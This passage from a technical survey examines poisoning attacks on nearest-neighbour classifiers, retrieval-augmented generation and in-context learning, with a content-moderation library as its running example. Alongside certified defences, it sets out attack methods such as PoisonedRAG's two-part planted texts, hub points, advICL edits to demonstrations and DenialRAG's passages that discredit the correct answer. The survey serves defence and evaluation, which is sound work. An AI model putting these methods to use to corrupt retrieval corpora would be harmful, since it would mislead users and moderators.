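Voting is no use when every label has the same number of examples, as in few-shot classification, where a system learns each class from a handful of labelled examples. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, compare distances instead. For each class $c$, their method measures the distance from the query to each of the $K$ examples, sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes a trimmed mean:

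$$R_c = \frac{1}{K-2M} \sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M} d_i^c$$

The classifier predicts the class with the smallest trimmed mean distance, $R_c$. If an attacker corrupts $e$ examples of the predicted class, the worst attack makes its $e$ smallest distances the largest, so the trimmed mean covers distances $e$ places higher in the original sorted list. In any other class, the worst attack makes the $e$ largest distances the smallest, so the mean covers distances $e$ places lower. The prediction cannot change if the predicted class's highest possible mean is still below the lowest possible mean of every other class.

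Suppose the winning class has distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and its only rival has 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With $M=1$, the trimmed means are 3 and 8. Corrupting one example in each class can move them to 4 and 7 at worst, so the label is safe. With $M=2$, only the middle distance counts, and corrupting two examples in each class can move the values to 5 and 6 at worst, so the label is still safe. The certificate requires $e \le M$, and $M$ must be less than half of $K$, so with five examples per class it can never cover more than two corruptions in one class.

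If the attacker has one budget for all classes, the method checks every way of splitting it between the winner and one rival, since corrupting a third class would not help the attacker. Wang and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that with one more corrupted example than it allows, some attack changes the label or produces a tie.

The FCert paper reports tests on three image datasets, using embeddings from CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, and on newsgroup posts. In these tests, FCert had higher certified accuracy than kNN, bagging and DPA, and without an attack it was about as accurate as standard few-shot methods. It was also fast, taking 0.36 milliseconds to classify a bird photograph with CLIP, compared with 0.39 for kNN and 13.92 for bagging.

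A later comparison is less flattering. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, tested the same kinds of method with five classes and ten examples per class. They also introduced LeFCert, which adds the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a dog" for each class. The table shows accuracy without an attack, followed by certified accuracy with three poisoned examples in total:

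| Method | CIFAR-FS (small photographs) | tieredImageNet (larger photographs) | CUB200-2011 (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 80%, 48% | 82%, 56% | 86%, 46% |
| DPA | 88%, 60% | 88%, 66% | 94%, 66% |
| FCert | 88%, 72% | 92%, 70% | 96%, 66% |
| LeFCert | 98%, 96% | 98%, 92% | 96%, 84% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so FCert's lead over DPA on tieredImageNet amounts to two images. FCert had no lead on the bird images, and with one poisoned example DPA was ahead by 92% to 88%. The text embeddings made a much larger difference than the trimming.

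With five poisoned examples, half of a class, all four methods certified nothing. LeFCert need not fail here, because it also uses the label texts, which the attacker cannot change. A classifier that used only the texts would keep its full accuracy however many examples were poisoned, though Lai and colleagues don't include one in their comparison. LeFCert multiplies the query's distance from each text by a figure computed from the examples, so the attacker can influence that part of the score too.

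A variant of LeFCert certified 48% of the tieredImageNet images against seven poisoned examples, but only by assuming that the attacker makes tiny changes to existing images and doesn't swap in different ones. It also took about an hour on a task that took the basic version about five seconds. Another variant certifies many queries against one shared budget. On CIFAR-FS with four poisoned examples, it reached 94%, compared with 90% for ordinary LeFCert and 37% for FCert, so most of the gain over FCert again came from the texts.

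FCert's rule could also work for retrieval if a system fetches the same number of posts for each label. Deleting the closest allowed posts brings in the next closest, and planting banned posts near the query pushes out the farthest banned ones. The certificate already covers both of these shifts in the sorted list. Since one replacement can delete an allowed post and plant a banned one, the operator should use the version that gives the attacker a separate budget for each class. The system can trim four posts at each end if it fetches ten per label, but none if it fetches two, as in *Class-RAG*.

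### Filtering the corpus before the vote

A defender can also use neighbours' labels to filter the stored examples. In 1972 Wilson proposed discarding examples that disagree with their three nearest neighbours, as Bahri and colleagues note. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to correctly labelled images that an attacker has altered slightly. For example, an altered image of a frog still looks like a frog to a person, but its features in the network resemble those of a particular aeroplane. Training on several such images makes the network classify that aeroplane as a frog.

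The altered frog images lie among clean aeroplane images in the network's feature space. The defence looks up each training image's k nearest neighbours in that space and discards the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. Peri and colleagues recommend a k more than twice the number of poisoned images, so that the poisoned images cannot form a majority. On CIFAR-10, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisoned images from one attack and all 510 from another, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks that succeeded against an undefended network succeeded after filtering. But these attacks were not designed to evade the filter, and Peri and colleagues warn that it may work less well when poisoned images do not cluster around the target.

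The filter fails when poisoned items form their own local majority. Suppose an attacker plants four banned posts at almost the same spot in an area of allowed ones. With k = 3, each planted post's nearest neighbours are the other three, so the filter keeps it. The filter also discards any allowed post whose three nearest neighbours are all planted, which can make the attack worse. With k = 7, each planted post has three banned neighbours and four allowed ones, so the filter removes all four planted posts.

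A wide filter can therefore protect a narrow vote. If the final vote uses k = 5, three planted posts can decide it, but a filter with k = 50 removes them first, so the attacker needs about 26 planted posts in that spot. The filter would also delete 20 honest examples of a new scam surrounded by allowed posts, because their labels also disagree with those of their neighbours.

Filtering also invalidates the vote-gap certificate. One planted post may cause the filter to discard several clean ones, so a single change to the corpus can take several votes from the winner.

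In Peri and colleagues' tests, the filter also became less reliable when the class under attack had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the others. Duplicating that class's examples until the classes were the same size fixed this. In a moderation library, though, duplicating the posts with a rarer label would also duplicate any that an attacker had planted with that label.

Tight clusters can be a sign of poisoning. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, study an attack that blends examples of one class and labels the results as another class. The poisoned items gather near the centre of the first class and form their own local majority. One of the paper's defences flags an item if the majority label among its neighbours differs from the majority in a neighbourhood twice as large. It caught 100% of the poisoned items on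 MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but 45% and 38% of the items it flagged were clean, many of them probably near the boundary between the classes.

A simpler defence ignored the labels and flagged any item whose average distance to its neighbours was unusually small. It made no mistakes on either dataset, but its distance threshold was chosen to give the best accuracy on data where the poisoned items were already known. It was also not tested against an attacker who spreads the items out. In a moderation library, honest reposts of the same message would also form tight clusters.

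## How do attackers get their examples retrieved?

A poisoned item can change the output for a query only if it is retrieved and then moves the output towards the attacker's label. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the item's label is enough to move the output once the item is retrieved, because each retrieved item votes regardless of its content. In retrieval-augmented generation, the text of a poisoned document usually has to both get the document retrieved and move the output.

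### One known query

To flip labels, an attacker needs access to the corpus and the embedding model to find the stored examples closest to the query. Flipping three of those labels is then enough to overturn the running example's vote of 8 to 3.

Planting examples takes less knowledge. If the system embeds queries and stored posts in the same way, a copy of the query lies at distance zero from it, so the attacker doesn't need to see the corpus or the model. The planted examples don't have to be exact copies. They only need to be closer to the query than the last neighbour relabelled by the method, described earlier, that Vartanian and colleagues use to count additions. In the running example, that neighbour is the ninth-nearest if the banned posts are the closest to the query, and the sixth-nearest if they are the farthest.

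In a moderation library, an example's label is probably harder to fake than its location. Anyone can write a post that resembles the one they plan to post next, but the system or a moderator decides the first post's label. The attacker therefore needs a careless moderator, a stolen account, or a post that correctly gets the other label. For example, a post that reports a threat by quoting it may lie close to the threat and still be correctly labelled "allowed".

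### Many queries and one budget

An attacker with many target queries and few examples wants the point inside as many as possible of the balls described earlier, one around each query. To find it, Vartanian and colleagues' program checks pairs of balls first, then groups of three, and so on, skipping any group that contains a smaller group with no common point. Because a full search can take exponential time, the program keeps the best point found so far and can stop at any moment. It then adds as many copies of that point to the corpus as the queries require and searches again with the remaining budget.

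If each search finds the best single point, this greedy method changes at least the following share of the predictions that the best possible attack would change:

$$\frac{1}{\lceil k/2 \rceil}\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the number of changes. The share is 63% with k = 1, 21% with k = 5 and about 11% with k = 11. The guarantee weakens because a larger k can require several copies at each point.

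The experiments used k = 1, the easiest case for an attacker. The corpus was either 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 6,000 sensor recordings of people's daily activities. The attacker knew the whole corpus and had 50 target queries from one class. Planting ten examples, or 0.1% of the MNIST corpus, changed the predicted label of more than half the targets on both datasets.

*Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* studies an attacker who flips labels instead. Given $n$ stored points with two possible labels, the attacker flips at most $m$ labels to change as many of the $n$ predictions as possible. Choosing flips greedily, one at a time, can be far from optimal. Suppose the attacker can make two flips. In one area, the first flip changes no predictions, because the neighbours are unanimous, but a second would change ten. In another area, the first flip changes two predictions and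 the second changes one more. A greedy attacker makes both flips in the second area and changes three predictions instead of ten.

The paper's algorithm avoids this by solving small areas completely, in three steps:

1. It cuts the space at random into clusters, using larger clusters where points are sparse.
2. Within each cluster, it tries every possible set of flips and records the best result for each number of flips.
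3. It divides the budget among the clusters by dynamic programming, which means that it adds one cluster at a time and keeps the best total for every budget so far.

The cut has to keep most points together with their neighbours, since otherwise the clusters would not be separate problems. Let $\gamma(p)$ be the distance from a point $p$ to its k-th nearest neighbour. The probability that the cut separates $p$ from another point $q$ is at most

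$$\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\cdot\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert}{\gamma(p)}$$

where the user chooses $\varepsilon$. None of the k neighbours is farther away than $\gamma(p)$, so the cut separates $p$ from each of them with probability at most $\varepsilon/k$, and from any of them with probability at most $\varepsilon$. On average, then, at most $\varepsilon n$ points lose a neighbour. The algorithm finds the best attack on all the others, so its result is on average within $\varepsilon n$ predictions of the best possible one. A second version, for a separate set of test queries, has the same guarantee with the number of test queries in place of $n$.

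With 40,000 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 4,000 predictions. A few flips could not change that many predictions, so the guarantee is uninformative about attacks that small.

For the running time, *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* gives

$$n \cdot 2^{2^{O(d+k/\varepsilon)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The time grows only in proportion to the corpus, but it explodes with $d$, with k and with the precision. Even this formula looks optimistic. The proof's limit on the size of a cluster contains the factor $2^{8dk/\varepsilon}$, in which $d$ and $k/\varepsilon$ are multiplied instead of added. In two dimensions, with k = 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that factor already exceeds four billion, so the limit doesn't rule out a cluster that contains the whole corpus. Trying every set of flips among just 100 points would take $2^{100}$ attempts.

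The paper reports no experiments, and nobody could run the algorithm on text embeddings. Its value is theoretical. It shows that, when there are few dimensions and k and the precision are fixed, a larger corpus alone doesn't make a near-optimal attack much harder to find. It also suggests using near-optimal poisoning to compare the robustness of different classifiers. For now, the greedy program gives a better idea of what an attacker could do in practice.

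### Points that are close to everything

In high dimensions, the best attack is harder to compute, but a good one is easier to find. Vartanian and colleagues also ran a small test on random data, with a corpus of 8 to 128 points and ten target queries, where they could find the best single point to plant. With normally distributed data, that point changed an average of 2.7 of the ten predictions in two dimensions and all ten in 32 dimensions.

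A likely reason is that high-dimensional data has hubs, points that are near neighbours of unusually many others. Suppose stored examples and queries follow the same bell curve in each of $d$ dimensions, with variance 1. The squared distance between two of these points averages $2d$, but the squared distance from a point to the centre averages $d$. In high dimensions, most distances are close to these averages, so an example planted at the centre is closer to most queries than a typical stored example is. In two dimensions, distances vary so much that many queries have a stored example closer than the centre. A large corpus weakens the effect because more queries have a stored example nearby.

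Hubs also occur in clean data, and an attacker who can flip labels can change more votes by starting with them. If an example is among the neighbours of 500 queries, flipping its label changes one vote for each of them.

One defence is to reduce the number of dimensions before searching for neighbours, but most of the attack's effect remains. Vartanian and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Cutting MNIST from 784 dimensions to 32 made the attack 26% less effective with one planted image and 12% less effective with 20, while the classifier's error rose only from 10.2% to 10.3%. On the activity data, the same cut made the attack 8% to 11% less effective and raised the error from 8.7% to 11.1%.

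Zhong and colleagues (2023) built something like artificial hubs for text. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), the method changes a passage's tokens (words or word fragments) to make the passage more similar to a set of training queries. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters. The resulting passages look like random characters, but a retriever returns them for many kinds of questions. If a classifier took a majority vote over the labels of the examples it retrieved, such a passage would count as much as any other neighbour, although a moderator who looked at it would notice something wrong.

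### A text in two parts

Random characters are not enough to attack a language model that reads the retrieved documents. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for the poisoned text. It must be among the k texts most similar to the question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer when the model reads it (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a text identical to the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer.

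The attack therefore joins two parts. The attacker has a language model write the content part, a short passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer, and checks that a model gives this answer when it reads the passage alone. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again. On average, this took fewer than three attempts per text. The retrieval part then makes the whole text similar to the question, in one of two ways:

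- In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see or query the retriever and simply uses the question itself.
- In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and replaces tokens, starting from the question, to raise the similarity further. This takes about 26 seconds per text.

In neither version does the attacker see the corpus or have access to the language model that will answer the question.

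Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three collections, with k = 5 and five planted texts per question. Natural Questions comes with a corpus of 2.7 million texts, HotpotQA with 5.2 million and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million. The answers can stand in for labels here, because every question has a short correct answer and one wrong answer that the attacker wants. The table gives the average share of the retrieved set that the planted texts filled, followed by the attack success rate, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model:

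| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Random-looking characters, by Zhong and colleagues' method | 99%, 1% | 100%, 1% | 97%, 3% |
| Content part only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Both parts, black-box | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |
| Both parts, white-box | 100%, 97% | 100%, 94% | 94%, 90% |

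The first two kinds of text dominated the retrieved set but had almost no effect. Zhong and colleagues designed their passages to be retrieved, not to persuade. The content part alone often succeeded because a passage on the right subject tends to resemble the question. On HotpotQA, the retrieval part was unnecessary.

Keeping the retriever secret gave almost no protection. An attacker who knew the retriever's parameters filled slightly more of the retrieved set but did no better at changing answers. Zou and colleagues suspect this is because the token replacements slightly damage the meaning of the text.

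The results were similar with seven other language models, including GPT-4, on which the black-box version succeeded for 92–97% of questions. The program counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. When Zou and colleagues checked the Natural Questions outputs by hand, most rates fell, by up to 8 percentage points. The attack also worked less well on systems that do more than read five texts. Two systems that assess retrieved texts before relying on them gave the attacker's answer for 70–87% of questions, and an agent that searches in several steps did so for 52–72%.

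These language models all date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may treat conflicting documents differently. But the retrieval half of the attack doesn't depend on the language model, so the planted texts would still end up in a better model's prompt.

A larger k helps the defender if the number of planted texts stays fixed. When k exceeded that number, clean texts filled the remaining places and the attack's success rate fell. But the attacker can plant more texts, and generating each one takes a few calls to a language model.

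*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one poisoned text per question, which is easier to plant and harder to notice. The paper treats the wording of this text as an optimisation problem and presents two variants of its attack, CorruptRAG. It reports that both outperform earlier attacks on several datasets. In a plain vote among five neighbours, one planted item would be two votes short of a majority. A single document can determine the answer only if the language model gives it more weight than the others, so CorruptRAG depends much more than PoisonedRAG on how the model weighs the retrieved documents.

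### Defending the retriever

Three simple defences target the wording of the poisoned texts. The first rephrases the question before retrieval, so that it no longer exactly matches the copy planted in the poisoned texts. This lowered the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The second looks for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the words. It had little effect, because each poisoned text combines an ordinary question with content written by a language model. The third removes exact duplicates, which had no effect because the five poisoned texts make the same claim in different words.

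In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested such defences with two older retrievers, Contriever and ANCE, and two newer ones, multilingual E5 and GTE-large. Their attacker takes three random, irrelevant documents for each query and adds text to get them retrieved. On Natural Questions, clean documents had a perplexity of 143. Documents with tokens optimised against Contriever reached 989, and those optimised against ANCE reached 5,726, which makes them easy to spot. Those optimised against multilingual E5 had a perplexity of only 113, lower than that of the clean documents, so a perplexity filter may offer little protection for newer retrievers even against optimised tokens.

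Their own defence, RAGPart, relies on the fact that a fragment of a document usually has an embedding similar to the whole document's. It splits each document into, say, five fragments and embeds them separately. It then averages the embeddings of every group of three, which gives ten versions of each document. The system searches all ten versions of the corpus and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

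If the added text sits in one or two fragments, averaging dilutes it. For one poisoned document, the guarantee requires that fewer than half of the ten versions are effective for the attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a version is effective only if it includes at least two poisoned fragments. They compare this with a simpler method that joins the fragments as text before embedding them, where they assume that one poisoned fragment is enough:

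| Poisoned fragments out of 5 | Effective versions if the text is joined first | Effective versions with RAGPart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With five fragments per document, RAGPart meets the condition for up to two poisoned fragments, and the simpler method never meets it. RAGPart needs at least seven fragments per document to meet the condition against three poisoned fragments.

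The condition becomes stricter when the attacker plants several documents. With $a$ poisoned documents, each must be effective in fewer than a share $1/(a+1)$ of the versions. If each is effective in three versions out of ten, the condition holds for two poisoned documents but not for three. With five documents, as in PoisonedRAG, each may be effective in at most one version out of ten. The guarantee also depends on a single poisoned fragment being harmless, which is plausible for averaged embeddings but not proven.

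RAGMask, the second defence, works at query time. It retrieves more documents than it needs, masks a few tokens at a time in each one and measures how far the similarity to the query falls. If masking some tokens causes a large drop, it removes those tokens and ranks the documents again. This works when a document ranks highly because of a small group of tokens, but an unpoisoned document that answers the query in a single sentence could also drop in the ranking.

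Pathmanathan and colleagues tried both defences on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial texts, against four attacks:

- optimised tokens in one place
- optimised tokens spread through the document
- a copy of the query
- paraphrases from a language model trained to get the document retrieved without copying the query

An attack counted as successful if at least one poisoned document was retrieved, regardless of any effect on a language model's output. Averaged over the four retrievers, the two defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, both reduced the success of all four attacks. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, but RAGMask kept more of the relevant documents. Rephrasing the documents worked against optimised tokens but failed against copied queries and the trained paraphrases.

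RAGPart embeds the fragments in advance, but with the settings above it has to search ten versions of the corpus for each query. RAGMask searches once, then computes many extra embeddings, 400 per query with 20 candidate documents of 200 tokens each and a 10-token mask.

RAGPart and RAGMask can only stop documents that don't belong in the results. If someone asks for a country's capital and a planted document names the wrong city, every fragment of that document is on topic, so checking relevance won't exclude it. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can overcome it. The limit appears to matter for PoisonedRAG, because a defence that perfectly removed the retrieval part of the attack would still leave the content part, which by itself succeeded on 57% to 100% of questions. In a moderation library, a mislabelled near-copy of the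 query is also relevant, so neither defence would keep it out of the vote.

RAGPart also invalidates the vote-gap certificate. One planted document can push a different clean document out of the results of each of the ten searches, so several clean documents may drop out of the final set.

### Five texts among 21 million

Zou and colleagues also attacked a chatbot with a corpus of 21 million passages from Wikipedia, reusing the questions from the three collections. These are the black-box results, with five planted texts for each question:

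| Corpus | Planted share of the corpus, per question | Planted share of the retrieved set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 2.7 million texts | 1 in 536,000 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, 5.2 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO, 8.8 million | 1 in 1.8 million | 89% | 91% |
| Wikipedia, 21 million | 1 in 4.2 million | 95–100% | 94–100% |

The planted share of the corpus varies by a factor of eight, but the attack's success rate doesn't change to match. The planted texts compete only with the few clean texts closest to the question, and a bigger corpus doesn't necessarily contain closer ones.

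Suppose an operator could guarantee that at most one text in a million is corrupt. In the Wikipedia corpus, that still allows 21 corrupt texts. Three are enough for a majority when k = 5, so the attacker could control the majority for seven different questions. In general, with an odd k and $n$ stored items, a limit on the corrupt share rules out a hostile majority only if it is below

$$\frac{k+1}{2n}$$

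For k = 5 and 21 million passages, this is about one in seven million, which is effectively a limit of two corrupt items.

The other option is to raise k in proportion to the size of the corpus. If 1% of a library of 40,000 posts may be corrupt, k has to exceed 800 to keep the corrupt posts from forming a majority around any query. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the documents. At that rate, about 1.4 million of the 21 million passages would be corrupt, and k would have to exceed 2.7 million.

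## What happens when a language model reads the retrieved examples together?

The vote-gap certificate works because there is a limit to how much one example can change the result. Suppose one replacement can shrink the gap between the winner's score $h^a$ and the runner-up's score $h^b$ by at most $\Delta$. For a query $x$ and retrieved set $E$, the label is then safe against $e$ replacements if

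$$h^a(x,E) - h^b(x,E) > e\,\Delta$$

In a plain vote, $\Delta$ is 2. When a language model reads all the items in one prompt, we cannot derive a useful value for $\Delta$ from the model's design. A replacement can be any text, and its effect depends on the other items, their order and what the model learned in training. One item can therefore in principle decide the output, even if all the others agree. Attack experiments can only give an upper bound on the tolerance.

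### Correct labels, altered text

An attacker can change a language model's output by editing the text of the examples in its prompt, even if every label stays correct, whereas in a vote an example's wording affects only whether it is retrieved. The experiments that first showed this date from 2023 and 2024 and are now of historical interest, because much more capable models have replaced the ones they tested.

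Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced an attack called advICL. It makes small changes to the demonstrations (the labelled examples in the prompt), such as swapping letters or replacing a word. It keeps the changes that most reduce the model's probability for the correct label, provided each demonstration stays similar to the original. The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-7B before and after the attack:

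| Task | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (topic of a text) | 71.0% → 28.8% | 78.4% → 6.8% | 77.8% → 1.8% |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 73.4% → 16.4% | 59.0% → 0.2% | 61.8% → 0.0% |
| TREC (type of question) | 53.4% → 31.0% | 51.0% → 11.0% | 58.4% → 5.4% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film review) | 69.0% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 45.8% | 92.2% → 40.2% |

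The paper concludes that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust, but the attacker could alter every demonstration, so the poisoning budget grew with k. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one altered demonstration does more harm among eight than on its own. On SST-2, accuracy under attack was the same with eight demonstrations as with one. The attack success rate still rose from 42% to 56%, because it measures the share of correct predictions that the attack turns wrong, and the model made more correct predictions before the attack when it had eight demonstrations.

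advICL tailors its changes to one query. A second version optimises them on several queries at once, and on DBpedia it overturned 72% of correct predictions for queries it had not seen.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the queries nor the model that will answer them. Their method, ICLPoison, alters up to five words, characters or tokens in each stored example. It picks the changes that most disturb the internal state of a model the attacker does have. The system then draws five demonstrations at random from the corpus. These are average accuracies over five classification datasets with the whole corpus altered:

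| Model | Clean examples | Random labels | Words replaced with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72.3% | 57.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 81.5% | 75.1% |

For all three models, replacing a few words did more damage than assigning labels at random, whereas random labels would do more damage in a vote. The comparison between models is uneven because He and colleagues built the poisoned examples on Llama 2 7B and then transferred them to the GPT models. When the examples were transferred to other open models, accuracy on SST-2 fell by over 30%.

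He and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on SST-2 with only part of the corpus poisoned. Accuracy fell by over 7% when a tenth of the examples were poisoned and by 15% when a fifth were. With five random demonstrations, poisoned examples would form a majority in fewer than 1% of prompts at the lower rate and about 6% at the higher. Poisoned demonstrations must therefore have changed many of the answers even when they were a minority in the prompt. Poisoning every example lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, so the loss was roughly proportional to the poisoned share.

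On SST-2, having GPT-4 rephrase the poisoned examples raised accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attacker had appended meaningless tokens, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when the attacker had used synonyms.

*From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025), a follow-up on tweets about a respiratory virus, is too weak to support any conclusion. With three possible labels, accuracy was 33.4% on clean demonstrations and 36.9% on poisoned ones, so the classifier did about as well as random guessing, and poisoning appeared to improve its accuracy. The paper's main finding is that poisoning changed 67% of the predictions, but two independent random guesses among three labels also differ 67% of the time. The paper also mentions a placeholder function that simulated the model's predictions.

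### Flipped labels and the size of the model

If a model treated its demonstrations as votes, flipping more than half the labels would reverse its answers. Whether this happens depends on the model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on six two-label tasks, giving them 16 demonstrations per label and flipping a growing share of the labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it mostly followed the false labels. Smaller models rarely fell below 50%, even with all labels flipped, because they relied on the usual meanings of labels such as "positive" and "negative".

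Training a model to follow instructions also made it less affected by flipped labels. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% accuracy when every label was flipped, while their instruction-tuned versions never did worse than random guessing.

Later results partly support the link with size. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) also found that larger models were easier to mislead with flipped labels. It tested Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, with 16 demonstrations in total, and the pattern held whether or not the models had been tuned to follow instructions. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned to give flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text, such as detecting hate speech.

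A small model can have a high tolerance, in the sense used here, by ignoring the examples. A model that ignores an attacker's false labels because they conflict with its training would probably also ignore many of the new labels that moderators assign when the policy changes.

### Retrieved demonstrations

In these experiments, the demonstrations were not chosen for their similarity to the query. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when a retriever picks similar ones. They used Llama 2 7B, 8-shot prompts (a shot is a demonstration) and six classification datasets. They also tested kNN-ICL, a hybrid that gives the language model's own prediction a weight of 80% and a nearest-neighbour vote a weight of 20%. The table shows the share of correct predictions that each attack turned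 wrong, averaged over the datasets and, for retrieval, over three retrievers:

| Attack | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations | kNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query altered with typos | 53.6% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Query altered with similar words | 55.7% | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Query altered with words that fit the context | 67.7% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Demonstrations altered by advICL | 24.1% | 30.1% | 77.2% |
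| Demonstrations' labels swapped | 88.8% | 90.2% | 65.2% |
| Labels swapped, second version | 59.8% | 54.7% | 61.4% |
| Half of the stored examples replaced with irrelevant ones | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.1% |

Retrieval made the system about 4 to 6 percentage points more robust to altered queries, but 6 points less robust to demonstrations altered by advICL. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower robustness to altered demonstrations to models relying too much on what they retrieve. The label-swap results don't clearly support that explanation. Retrieval made almost no difference against the first version of the swap and helped against the second, mostly because of a large improvement on TREC.

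The way kNN-ICL measures similarity can explain the hybrid's result for advICL. It compares the language model's outputs, and it computes each stored example's output from a prompt that contains other examples. One altered example can therefore shift the positions of many others, so the nearest-neighbour vote may not limit the effect of each example as it normally should. The vote-gap theorem assumes that such shifts cannot happen.

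Yu and colleagues also propose a defence called DARD, which attacks the training examples in advance. It adds the successful alterations to the corpus with their correct labels, so that an altered query can retrieve similarly altered examples. For RTE, this added 16,206 examples. A prompt can include only one version of each original example, because prompts full of near-copies reduced both accuracy and robustness.

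The 15% reduction in attack success reported for DARD in the paper's summary compares results from two different retrievers. With the same retriever, DARD lowered average attack success across the three query attacks from 74% to 63% with BM25, which matches words, and from 88% to 59% with SBERT, which compares embeddings. Yu and colleagues tested DARD only on RTE and only against altered queries, so its effectiveness against poisoned demonstrations is unknown.

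### What gives one item more influence

Corrupted examples do more harm when they are relevant to the query. Replacing half of the stored examples with irrelevant ones had little effect in Yu and colleagues' tests, while small edits to relevant demonstrations changed many answers. An attacker who can only insert unrelated material should therefore achieve little, unless the system refuses to answer without relevant evidence.

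*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that the position of a single planted passage had little effect on whether the attack succeeded, although earlier research found that reordering demonstrations can change a model's accuracy. The *DenialRAG* tests used question answering, so the correct and planted answers again stand in for labels.

Zhurekbay and colleagues found a stronger effect from what the passage claims about the correct answer. Earlier attacks usually left that answer out, in case mentioning it prompted the model to answer from its training. DenialRAG names the correct answer in a passage of at most 100 words, calls it a misconception or out of date, and gives the wrong answer as the correction. When the researchers removed parts of the passage one at a time, the denial had the most influence of the parts they tested. Nearest-neighbour voting has no equivalent, because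 each example only adds a vote for its own label and cannot discredit another example's vote.

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four differently worded attacks that also plant one document, including one that cites invented experts and one that presents the wrong answer as a recent update. DenialRAG was the most effective on all three datasets with Mistral 7B, but other attacks were stronger against some of the other seven models.

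Invented detail can also help an attack. In an example from *MIRAGE* (2025), a planted document about a plane crash cited fabricated findings by US aviation authorities. The model based its answer on this document and dismissed a genuine Reuters report as an early and conflicting account.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) found that telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence made it endorse the attacker's claim more often. With one planted passage per question, the instruction raised the share of answers that endorsed the claim, as judged by another language model, from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. The paper doesn't establish why, and the result comes from only one wording of the instruction, tested on Llama 3 8B.

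Dahal and Xiong also tested passages meant to mislead the model only in combination with genuine documents, but these rarely worked as intended. Of 311 attempts on Llama 3 8B, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only 7 of those needed both the planted passage and the genuine evidence. With Llama 3.1 70B, none did.

### From one poisoned item to five

Some recent experiments vary the number of poisoned items directly. Dahal and Xiong used texts from PoisonedRAG, the attack described earlier, and had the system retrieve five passages per question. The table shows how many of 100 answers contained the attacker's wrong answer:

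| Questions and model | No planted passages | 1 planted passage | 5 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 57 | 95 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 5 | 72 | 98 |

Much of the damage comes from the first planted passage. In a vote among five passages, one planted passage would lose if the other four agreed on the correct answer. The comparison with a vote is less clear here, because some of the genuine passages may not contain the answer.

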